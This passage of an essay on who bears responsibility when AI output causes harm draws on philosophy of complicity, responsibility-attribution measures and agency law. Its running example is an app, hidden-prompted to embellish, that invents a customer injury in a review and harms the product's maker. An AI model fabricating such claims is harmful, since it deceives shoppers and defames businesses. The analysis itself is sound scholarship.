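Many philosophers deny that such gaps are common. Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from not controlling an action to not being responsible for it. Nyholm's counterexample is a device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who knows the device is dangerous and switches it on anyway is responsible for the damage precisely because they could not predict what it would do. Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". It matters most for the blender review, because the user and the app's owner could both have foreseen some kind of fabrication.

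In the remaining cases, everyone was careful and the harm still happened. One view is that these are accidents, like a bite from a well-trained dog with an attentive owner. List disagrees because these harms, unlike natural disasters, have an agent behind them. But a dog is also an agent in this undemanding sense, and few people think somebody must take the blame when such a dog bites.

Others accept that individual responsibility leaves a gap and fill it with the responsibility of designers and companies. List thinks people can be responsible for an AI's actions if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use (as an owner or regulator might), or designed it. He doubts their combined responsibility will always match the harm. The company's own responsibility may make up some of the shortfall. Suppose one employee of the review app wrote the hidden prompt asking for vivid experiences, another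 chose a model that tends to embellish, and a third received complaints about invented accidents and filed them under "tone". None of them knew enough to see the danger, but the company had all the information and no procedure for putting it together. It is reasonable to blame the company for that, and often the managers who should have set up such a procedure.

Society can also accept the responsibility gap. Matthias notes that when a remotely driven Mars rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society absorbs the loss. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, in an article on self-driving cars that Nyholm discusses, propose spreading the cost of crashes across all users through a tax or compulsory insurance, since all users impose the same risk and only bad luck determines who crashes. John Danaher worries that such schemes overlook victims' desire for punishment, since people who suffer serious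 harm usually want someone to be punished as well as to be compensated. If there is no suitable target, they may try to punish whichever human is nearest.

Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, people can still have other kinds of responsibility. If nobody deserved blame for the cut hand, the user would still owe the blender's maker a correction, and the app's owner would still have to repair the app.

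### Complicity without a culprit

A getaway driver does not rob the bank but is responsible for helping. A user who gives a vague instruction may seem like a similar accomplice, who contributes a little to a wrong that the AI carries out.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone an accomplice. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases complicity on intentional participation. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where no single crew made much difference to the firestorm, but each crew took part on purpose and is accountable for what they all did. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), emphasise contribution instead. In their view, an accomplice is someone who contributes to another person's wrong and knows, or should know, that they are doing so, even if they hate the result. How blameworthy the accomplice is depends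 on how bad the wrong was, how freely and knowingly they acted, how much their act contributed, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

On both accounts, an accomplice must help a wrongdoer, so if the AI cannot do wrong, the user cannot be its accomplice. The user is still responsible. Criminal law has long treated a person who acts through someone who cannot be guilty as the wrongdoer. For example, an adult who sends a small child into a shop to bring out a watch is the thief, not the thief's accomplice. By the same reasoning, a user who gets an app to write a lie about a blender is the liar. The name-only user's carelessness is also a wrong of their own, so they can be responsible for it without being an accomplice.

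Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes an 1861 English statute under which anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a serious offence is liable to the same trial and punishment as the main offender. He would abandon accomplice liability altogether.

Complicity is a more useful concept for the people who build, deploy or use the AI. If the app's owner knows that customers post the reviews as genuine, and writes the hidden prompt to make the reviews more convincing, the owner is helping customers deceive shoppers. Lepora and Goodin's factors would all count heavily against the owner, who planned the service and profits from the deception. They would count much less against the developer of a general-purpose model who knows only that a small fraction of its millions of users post fake reviews. On Kutz's account, even an engineer who wrote a few lines of the review app's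 code could be accountable, if they meant to contribute to the app's purpose.

### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

Bartling and Fischbacher's formula divides responsibility into shares that must add up to one, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Michael Zimmerman rejected this idea in the 1980s, and Alex Kaiserman, who largely agrees with him, calls it the "pie fallacy". On their view, how responsible a person is depends on what they did, how freely they did it and what they could foresee, not on anyone else's guilt.

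Sara Bernstein's assassin cases help show why. If one assassin shoots a man dead, the assassin is fully responsible. Suppose a second assassin fires at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed the victim. It would be odd if the second shot halved the first assassin's responsibility. The equivalent in the blender case is a user who dictates "it cut my hand" to an app whose hidden prompt already demands an injury in every bad review. Either instruction alone would have produced the false claim, and neither the user nor the app's owner can use the other as an excuse.

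Suppose instead that the victim is unusually tough and only the two bullets together can kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is still as responsible as a lone killer, because every killing depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and it shouldn't matter that one of these conditions is another person's shot. Kaiserman replies that the missing vest is only a background condition, whereas the second shot is part of the cause. He concludes that each assassin only contributed to the death and is therefore less responsible for it than a lone killer would be. On his view, this reduction doesn't depend on anyone else being guilty, so it would be just as large if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by accident.

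This means that the responsibility of someone using an AI can fall without anyone else's rising. Kaiserman gives the example of a bomb whose fuse goes out. If a passing enemy of the victim relights it, the bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had burned down by itself. The bomber's responsibility seems to fall by about the same amount if lightning relights the fuse. So a system's unexpected contribution may reduce a user's responsibility whether or not the system is an agent, and much of the argument about its status is unnecessary for judging the user.

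The difficult part is deciding what counts as background. Kaiserman thinks we treat whatever is normal as background, meaning whatever is typical, works as designed or is permitted. When the review app receives only a product's name, it typically makes up a customer's experience, and its owner designed it to do so, but this is hardly permitted. The user who posts the review is fully responsible for what follows if we treat the invention as background, like a candle's tendency to burn, but has only contributed to it if we treat the invention as a wrong by the app's owner. The second description seems fairer for a user who is new to the app than for one who has seen it make up a dozen injuries.

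Bernstein doubts that any of this can be made precise. She argues that our moral judgements about such cases draw on conflicting ideas of causation, and that no leading theory of causation captures the differences in contribution that seem to matter. Her doubts are a reason to distrust exact percentages, but they don't affect the case of the two deadly bullets.

Causing only part of a harm doesn't necessarily reduce a person's blame for it. The two assassins who needed each other's bullets each aimed to kill and believed that one shot would be enough. The victim's toughness was a matter of luck, so each assassin arguably deserves as much blame as a lone killer. Similarly, when a user and an app's owner have both been reckless about the same false claim, we can blame each of them fully for their own recklessness. The two amounts of blame don't have to add up to a fixed total.

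Two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm, but they cannot each owe the whole loss as separate damages. If the false review costs the blender's maker $90,000, double payment would give the maker $180,000. Somebody has to decide who pays how much, and what one party pays usually reduces what the other still owes.

In "Partial Liability" (2017), Kaiserman argues that wrongdoers should pay only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to the loss, so their payments cover all of it only if wrongdoing was the entire cause. If the user's carelessness and the owner's hidden prompt each contributed a third, the user and the owner would owe $30,000 each. The developer would owe the remaining $30,000 if the model's invention counts as the developer's wrong. If it counts as more like an accident that is nobody's fault, the blender's maker has to bear that loss despite having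 done nothing wrong.

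## Can the AI's contribution be measured?

A rule that makes each party pay in proportion to its contribution requires a figure for each contribution, and the thirds in the $90,000 example were made up. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate these figures. Applied to the same blender review, they can assign the user anywhere from none to all of the responsibility. The blender numbers here are also invented, but they show how each calculation works and where it goes wrong.

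### Counting bits

Information theory measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, in units called bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose the review app could produce 1,024 different reviews, all equally likely before the user types anything. Picking out one of them takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The user types the blender's name and the word "review", which leaves 256 possible reviews. This halves the number twice, so the user supplied 2 bits. The system supplied the other 8 by choosing one of the 256.

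In symbols, P is the prompt and O is the output. H(O), the entropy of the output, is the uncertainty before anyone knows the prompt (10 bits). H(O|P) is the uncertainty left once the prompt is known (8 bits). The difference, I(P;O), is the information the prompt carries about the output (2 bits). The user's share is I(P;O)/H(O), or 20%. H(O|P) can also be used by itself to measure latitude, which is how much the instruction left open.

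Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) calculated the human share of real texts in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*. They compared the probability that a language model assigns to a text with and without the prompt, to measure how much less surprising the prompt made the text. For news stories and the abstracts of papers and patents, the human share was highest when models polished a finished piece, lower when they wrote one from a summary, lower still from a title, and lowest from just a subject. Poems showed the same pattern, but had no subject-only version. In a collection of real chats, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative-writing request 16.14%. Human judges agreed with the measure about which of two texts had more human input in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, although the researchers only used pairs whose scores were more than ten percentage points apart.

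Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed an earlier measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It applies to people who work with automated systems, such as an operator who approves the targets that a weapon selects. The human's share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once we know everything the automation did, divided by the total uncertainty about that action. Suppose the review app recommends posting half of its drafts, and the user overrules one recommendation in ten, whether it is to post or not. The total uncertainty about posting is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation leaves 0.47 bits, so the user's share is 47%. A user who always follows the recommendation has a share of zero.

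The two measures give different results when a system does as it is told. Xie and colleagues credit the human with everything the prompt explains, while Douer and Meyer credit the human only with what the automation cannot explain. So a user who types the bare prompt and always posts the draft unchanged gets 20% on Xie and colleagues' measure and 0% on Douer and Meyer's.

That zero is awkward for anyone who wants to assign blame, because the user got it by never checking. Douer and Meyer measure causal influence, which they distinguish from the duties that come with a person's role. They conclude by warning designers and regulators that a person can be "in the loop", with the final say, and still have very little effect on what happens.

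A worse problem is that both measures weight every bit equally. The dictated lie, "say this blender cut my hand, one star", might supply only 20 of the review's 200 bits, or 10%, yet it supplies everything harmful in the review. Xie and colleagues warn against treating an informational contribution as a judgement about creativity or authorship, and the warning applies at least as strongly to guilt.

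### Did the harm depend on it?

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern judge a factor's responsibility by whether the outcome depended on it, not by quantity. They define its degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing that factor alone would change the outcome.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, switching one vote would not change the result. Five other people would have to switch first, making it 6 to 5, before one more switch would change it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5 to begin with, k is 0 and each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

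The blender review, with its invented injury, would not exist if either the prompt or the system had been missing, so k is 0 for both and the measure counts each as fully responsible. The result would be the same if the user had dictated the lie or had written four hundred words, so the measure does not distinguish these cases.

When the measure does discount responsibility, it can do so for a bad reason. In the earlier example, a user dictates an injury to an app whose hidden prompt already requires one. Either instruction is enough, so k is 1 for both the user and the app's owner, and each one's responsibility drops to one half. The two assassins whose bullets were each deadly would get the same discount, which is no more convincing for the user and the owner than it is for them.

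The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and back the same candidate. If the larger block can be split, a 4–4 split would let the voter with 3 votes decide the election, so that voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If each block must vote as one, that voter could not have changed the outcome, and the degree is zero.

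Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. In their firing squad example, one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the blender case, a user who reasonably put the chance of an invented injury at one in a hundred would have a degree of blame of only 0.01, even though the review could not have existed without their prompt.

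### Splitting the total

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) traces the Shapley value to the economic problem of sharing out a surplus that several producers created together. If the parties arrived one at a time, each could be credited with the difference its arrival made. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

The blender case has two possible orders. If the prompt comes first, nothing happens until the system is added, so the system gets all the credit. If the system comes first, the prompt gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages these results and gives each a half, while Chockler and Halpern's method gives each a full 1. Neither result changes if the prompt shrinks from four hundred words to two, because when both parties are necessary, neither calculation uses anything else about them.

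Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend the Shapley value as a way to divide a group's blame. They rely on a proof that it is the only method meeting three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the parties changes nothing, and a party that contributes at least as much to every possible grouping never gets a smaller share. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied it to lawsuits where the damage from each wrongful act depended on earlier acts, and found that the results fitted some past judgments well.

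Anyone who denies that responsibility is a fixed sum will reject the first condition. It seems the philosopher David Cooper would too. In his 1968 analogy, which Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, a stew tastes good because of how its ingredients combine, and it makes no sense to say that the onions provided 15% of the flavour.

The method does worse with three parties. In the earlier case, a user dictates an injury to an app whose hidden prompt also demands one. The review requires the model and at least one of the two instructions. Across the six orders in which the three could arrive, the model makes the difference in four and each instruction in one. The model's share is therefore two-thirds, while the user who dictated a lie gets one-sixth. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a related objection, that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever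 contributes more to a task, which is often not how people judge a collaboration. The model contributed most to the review because it wrote it, which is a poor reason to give it, or its developer, most of the blame.

### How much more likely did each choice make the injury?

A better measure would look at how much each party's choices raised the probability of the harmful feature, which here is the cut hand.

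Suppose that in one app the bare prompt produces an invented injury 60% of the time. The user didn't ask for an injury, so the companies' choices need checking. If deleting the hidden line about a vivid personal experience cuts the rate to 4%, that line, which the app's owner wrote, added 56 points. The remaining 4 points come from the model and whatever else is in the app. In a second app, the same prompt produces an invented injury 1% of the time, but the rate rises to 95% when a user adds "say it cut my hand". The user's request accounts for 94 of those 95 points.

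The other measures capture little of this. The bare prompt is necessary in both apps, so Chockler and Halpern's method assigns the user full responsibility in both, and the Shapley value assigns the user half in both. Counting bits could give 20% in both.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner developed a formal version of the idea in 2018, which Friedenberg and Halpern summarise. Take the probability of the harm given what a person did, and subtract its probability given something else they could have done. Then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost more:

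(p − p′) × (N − c)/N

Here p and p′ are the two probabilities, c is the extra cost of the alternative, and N sets how heavily costs count. If removing the hidden line would cost the app's owner a tenth of N in lost business, the owner's score is 0.56 × 0.9, or about 0.50.

The formula uses the probabilities the person believed, or ought to have believed. Suppose the bare-prompt user of the first app could have cut the rate of invented injuries from 60% to 1% by adding "use only facts from the product page". A newcomer with no reason to expect invented injuries would have seen almost no difference between the two prompts, and scores close to zero. A user who has watched the app invent a dozen injuries scores close to 0.59, because adding the words would have taken no effort. Rerunning the app can establish the real rates, but someone still has to judge what the user should have known about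 them.

This measure can also understate blame when people cause harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a hundred fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each is almost certain that ten others will overfish, so each believes that holding back would change nothing, and each scores near zero even though the fish die out. A user who dictates a lie that the hidden prompt also requires can make the same excuse, since removing either instruction leaves the rate at 95%. Friedenberg and Halpern assess what the group could have done together and then divide the blame with the Shapley value. For the blender, it is simpler to test each instruction with the other one removed. Each then raises the rate from 1% to 95%, so neither the user nor whoever wrote the hidden prompt can claim that their instruction made no difference.

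### What the test needs

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) built a procedure of this kind in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They run a prompt many times and use a classifier to score how often, or how strongly, the outputs show some feature. Then they replace parts of the prompt with underscores, run it again, and look for the smallest set of words whose removal brings the score below a chosen threshold. In one demonstration, they asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, for "a horrible short story about a dog" a hundred times. Removing "horrible" made the stories positive on average, though many were still gloomy.

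Running the same prompt on two models can also help measure the AI's contribution. If the output includes an invented injury in 27 of 100 runs on one model and 3 of 100 on the other, the user's wording cannot explain the difference, because both models received the same prompt.

A single rerun proves almost nothing, and rare features take many runs to find. If the true rate of invented injuries is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred runs will produce none, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A low rate doesn't clear the company of responsibility, because although a 1% event is bad luck for one user, an app that handles a million such requests would produce about 10,000 invented injuries.

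The test also needs a neutral baseline, since any change to a prompt may change the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. An expert witness who claims that a phrase in the user's prompt caused the cut hand should have to show that neutral rewordings don't have the same effect.

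How much risk the bare prompt in the first app adds depends on the baseline. It may add none compared with other ordinary requests for a review, but it adds 59 points compared with a request that insists on facts from the product page. A reasonable baseline is what an honest person with the same aim would typically have typed, so someone has to judge what that would be before the counting starts.

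Finally, the tester needs the same version of the model with the same settings, and a log containing the hidden prompt, the conversation and anything else the system read. A substitute model won't work for measuring the rate of invented injuries, because models differ so much. Xie and colleagues did find that one model could stand in for another when estimating the human share of a text, which is useful because many companies do not release the probabilities. The companies hold nearly all of what the tester needs, so neither the user nor the blender's maker can run the test without their cooperation or a court order.

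### Are the two too entangled to separate?

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang argue that human and machine contributions can become inseparable because of how the newest AI agents behave, which they call "fluid agency". An agent chooses each step partly at random, so small differences grow as it works. It responds to everything earlier in the exchange, and it adapts to the user while the user adapts to it. In one of their examples, a scholar's past requests emphasised comparative constitutional law, and a research agent later adds foreign cases to a report without being asked. The idea could be the agent's own, or it could reflect the scholar's earlier preference.

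Mukherjee and Chang don't think better records would solve this. A log shows the inputs and outputs, but not how the system incorporated the user's feedback or where an idea began. They propose "functional equivalence", which means that if reasonable record-keeping cannot separate the person's and the AI's contributions, the law should treat them as equivalent when it assigns rights and responsibilities. They do not mean that machines have the same moral standing as people. For creative work, the rights would normally go to the person who directed the process. For injuries, courts would look at who controlled the risk beforehand instead of trying to trace the cause. That could mean strict liability for developers in high-risk areas and wider liability for organisations that deploy AI, reduced for those that tested and monitored it properly. For common, less serious harms, they suggest compensation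 funds that pay without proof of fault, like the one for vaccine injuries in the United States.

They exempt older generators that simply answer a prompt, because the roles there remain clear. Tracing is therefore probably not in dispute for the one-shot blender review. They expect the user to be liable in such cases, arguing that the user controls the output by rewording prompts and choosing among the results. That is hard to accept for the app that invents an injury 60% of the time.

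Randomness alone is not much of an obstacle to measuring the AI's contribution. Nobody can say why a particular run produced a cut hand, but several hundred runs can show which instruction made cut hands common. The test only has to show what happens to the harmful feature when one instruction changes, not where an idea began.

The AI's contribution is harder to measure in a long exchange. Suppose a user and an app work on the review for twenty turns. At turn six the app asks whether anything dangerous happened. The user mentions that the lid once came loose, the app offers to make this more vivid, the user agrees, and by turn twenty the review describes blood on the worktop. A tester can restore the conversation up to turn six, delete the app's question and run the system again. But the user's next message was a reply to that question, and the tester can't find out what the user would have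 written without it. Asking the user in court is not much help, since they have a strong incentive to say they would never have mentioned the lid.

People may not know how much the AI contributed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues that traced influence through conversations turn by turn. The research suggested that AI had limited influence on people's overall direction, but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, which users did not always notice. The paper adds that such traces are evidence about who contributed what, but do not determine who is accountable. A trace would still be useful in the blender case, because it would show that the app raised the subject of danger and offered to embellish, and that the user, who knew there had been no blood, accepted.

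If the company has replaced the model since the review was written, rerunning the prompt measures the new model. The company can avoid this by keeping old versions, so the problem is record-keeping rather than entanglement. An agent that searched the web or exchanged emails is harder to test because the tester would need to recreate the pages and replies it saw.

Memory falls somewhere in between. Many systems store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If the company saved the notes as they were on the day of the request, a tester can run the request with and without them. Suppose the rate of invented injuries is 40% with the notes and 2% without. The notes then clearly caused most of the invented injuries, but they may contain the user's own complaints, the system's exaggerated summary of them, or both. To find out, the tester would have to go back through months of conversations,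 and at some point the scholar's foreign cases become a fair comparison.

So Mukherjee and Chang are right about some cases, but fewer than their argument suggests. Even in a long collaboration where nobody could say who was responsible for the style, it may be easy to find the turn where the injury first appeared. Their own proposal also depends partly on tracing who contributed what. They would keep users responsible for foreseeable misuse, and a court can't identify misuse without knowing what the user asked for. They also call on researchers to combine large logs of human–AI interaction with causal models and Shapley values, to give courts the kind of statistical evidence that courts already accept in discrimination cases. If a court could rely on that evidence, the contributions can't be entirely inseparable.

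## What does the law of agents and contractors say about unclear instructions?

Courts were deciding who should bear the loss from unclear orders long before anyone proposed measuring contributions in bits. When one person gave an unclear order and another filled it in badly, courts looked at what the order had left open and whether the second person had filled the gap sensibly. They rarely needed to assign percentages of responsibility.

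An agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and who can make contracts that bind the principal. A bank is its customer's agent when it makes a payment. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) said that the bank's duty to use reasonable care and skill applies only where the contract leaves it "any latitude" in how it does the work. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each of the two payments, she confirmed them, and the couple lost most of their savings. She argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. But if a customer orders a transfer without saying how, the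 bank must choose the method carefully, and if the wording is unclear, it must interpret the wording carefully.

That is close to the distinction between executing and interpreting an instruction, with the duty of care attached to interpreting. But it covers only what a bank owes its own customer. Someone who follows an order to write a lie about a blender cannot defend themselves against the blender's maker by saying the order was clear, because the maker never agreed to it.

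### Five hundred tons of sugar

The leading case on ambiguous orders is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. A merchant in England had written to agents in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar, up to a price that included freight and insurance. He added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents sent about 400 tons. The merchant refused it because he had wanted a single cargo of at least 450 tons. The agents had read the letter as allowing them to send the sugar in parts. The House of Lords ruled for the agents, reversing an appeal court's decision. When an order can reasonably be read in two ways and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal cannot reject the result by saying he meant the other.

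American courts adopted the rule. A New York court stated it in *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), and in 1935 the Supreme Court of Colorado quoted a version that excuses a "reasonable but erroneous interpretation" of ambiguous orders. In practice, the rule puts the risk of a reasonable misunderstanding on the person who could have written the instructions more clearly.

The law can also protect third parties who deal with an agent acting on unclear instructions. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon, a London merchant, Samuel Weiss, telegraphed his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent took this to mean that he should accept the renewed offer, and he did. The court held Weiss to the contract because the seller was as entitled as the agent to rely on an honest reading of the telegram.

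Even so, an agent's discretion has limits. In an 1830 case, an agent who had undertaken to sell stock when the price was at 85 or over had to sell at 85 rather than wait for a higher price. Judges also read broad authority as authority to act in the usual way, so a stockbroker whose client says only "sell my shares" cannot sell them on credit. On that approach, "sort out this blender business" covers a complaint to the seller but not a campaign of hostile reviews.

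### When the agent should ask

The agent in Mauritius would have needed weeks to get a question back to the merchant. A century later, judges had less reason to excuse an agent who didn't ask. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit, Lord Justice Robert Goff said that when an ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, an agent who has time may well have to get it clarified before acting, especially with modern communications. Leggatt quotes the passage and treats it as part of acting reasonably, so an agent who guesses when a phone call would have settled the matter risks losing the protection of *Ireland v Livingston*.

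People disagree about when a problem with an instruction is obvious enough to require checking. In the 1920s a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have checked with him. The House of Lords accepted that a bank can owe a duty to check, but found that this bank had not breached it. American law also allows for emergencies, when an agent may have to do their best with the instructions they have.

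An AI system can ask its user a question in seconds and at almost no cost, so lack of time will seldom excuse a failure to ask, unless the user has left the system running unattended or told it not to ask. Companies now write standards for when their models should ask.

### What the agent knows the principal wants

Judges in the United States often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct call for or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding what to do. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction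 in context. In Open Casebook's example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

An agent's incidental acts can bind the principal to contract terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case about homeowners whose roofers had ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms, although they had probably never seen them. People whose AI agent clicks "I agree" while shopping for them may face a similar argument.

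Under the Restatement, an agent may not choose a reading they know the principal does not want, even if the wording allows it. The English rule only implies this, through the word "honestly". In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), the reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, describes a duty to interpret instructions faithfully, according to what the agent reasonably believes the principal would want when the agent acts. Suppose a user has complained to an AI agent for weeks about people who air their disputes in public. The instruction "Get my money back for this blender" then does not cover posting hostile reviews, even if they would get the refund.

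The same test counts against principals who hint. If Henry II's knights knew that he wanted Becket dead, his complaint was an order, however innocent the words. If they only guessed, it was an order only if a reasonable knight would have guessed the same.

### Employees and contractors

Rules of interpretation decide whether a principal has to honour a contract, and whether the principal or the agent bears a loss. When a stranger is hurt, the kind of working relationship between the two matters more. Under the Restatement, as excerpted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is vicariously liable for torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes work the employer assigned and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does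 not intend to serve the employer at all. For example, a delivery driver who borrows the van for a friend's wedding two hundred miles away and hits someone on the way is outside the scope.

An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it never ordered the act, or had forbidden it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across a rival bus anyway and overturned it. The company was liable because the driver had been doing its business, however badly. The usual justification is that anyone who chooses to work through other people, controls what they do and takes the profit should also be responsible for the foreseeable harm. How much latitude the employee had makes little difference to the victim's claim against the employer, because courts generally add the employee's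 share of fault to the employer's.

Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm says what the roof should be like, and the firm decides how to do the work. If a roofer carelessly drops a slate on a passer-by, the firm is normally liable rather than the homeowner, because the firm controlled the work and could train its staff, price the risk and insure against it. The homeowner may still be liable for picking a plainly incompetent firm, insisting on the dangerous method, or keeping control of the part of the job that went wrong. Hirers also remain liable for some especially dangerous work and for certain duties that they cannot legally hand over.

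Letting someone else decide how to do a job can reduce a person's liability, but only because a business that can answer for the harm takes the liability on. A user who argues that the AI chose how to do the task is claiming the position of a homeowner who hired a roofing firm. That argument fails if no business takes on the liability as the roofing firm would.

Occasionally an AI agent hires a human contractor. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can do this for errands. One advertisement asked for someone to hand "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. If the courier knocked over a cyclist on the way, the courier would be liable like any other contractor, and David probably would not. David might be liable if his agent had hired someone obviously unfit for the job, though he may not have known that it had hired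 anyone.

### Building to a customer's design

Makers and builders have a defence when they followed detailed instructions. In American negligence law, a maker who follows a customer's design is not usually liable for a defect in it, because the customer has often employed engineers and the maker has no reason to second-guess them. The defence fails if the danger was so obvious that a competent maker would have objected. A workshop that builds a ladder to a customer's drawing can rely on the drawing for the spacing of the rungs, but not if it specifies rungs that are obviously too weak to hold a person.

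The best-known version protects military suppliers. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court laid down three conditions under which such a supplier is not liable for a design defect:

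- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The court said that a general decision about the equipment is not enough. If an official orders a batch of standard helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has made no real choice about hatches. If a contract for an air conditioner specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still add whatever safety feature state law requires. Lower courts later held that an official who signs off on a supplier's drawings without substantive review has not approved them in the relevant sense.

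This is the harmful-feature idea in another setting, and a user who clicks "approve" on an unread draft looks rather like the official with the rubber stamp. But an AI company could not invoke *Boyle* directly against a private user's victim, because the decision rests on the federal government's freedom to make its own design choices.

In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), George Spearin was building a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard and had rerouted a sewer as the government's plans required. After heavy rain, the sewer burst and flooded the site. The Supreme Court held that a builder who has to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them, even if the contract also requires the builder to inspect the site and check the plans.

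Later courts confined the rule to design specifications, which prescribe details such as materials, dimensions and methods. A performance specification sets only the result, such as a dock that stays dry, and leaves the method to the contractor, who then usually bears the risk that it fails. Most contracts contain both kinds of requirement, so judges look at the specific requirement that caused the problem. Contractors who bid for government work also have to ask about any glaring contradiction in the documents, much as Goff's agent does.

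In these terms, the blender request that gives only a name is a loose performance specification. The instruction "Say this blender cut my hand" is a design specification for the one sentence that matters.

### When the agent is not a person

An AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The standard definition, which DeMott quotes, requires two persons, one of whom owes the other loyalty and agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of its user. *Ireland v Livingston* protects agents from paying for a reasonable mistake, but a chatbot doesn't need that protection because it has no money.

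The company behind the system is a legal person and could in principle be the user's agent, but a case that DeMott discusses suggests that this would be hard to establish. Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service let customers choose the dates, the area, a minimum star rating and the most they would pay, and Priceline then chose the hotel. It accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and kept the difference without telling the customer. Customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and owed them loyalty. They lost because the court did not accept that Priceline was their agent. A company that answers millions of requests under its own terms would probably win for the same reason. The argument for agency seems stronger if the company's product negotiates and signs contracts for a particular customer.

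The reasons behind these rules apply to AI more easily than the rules themselves do. Courts have tended to put losses on people who could have written a clearer order, asked a quick question, controlled the work or insured it. With an AI system, the user writes the order, but the developer largely determines whether the system asks about an obvious ambiguity. If it never asks, the developer may have been careless in building it that way.

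In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

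The tribunal based its decision on the airline's own carelessness towards a customer who had asked a clear question, so it did not need the law of agency. The decision does not bind other courts, but a higher court is unlikely to find the airline's suggestion any more convincing.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

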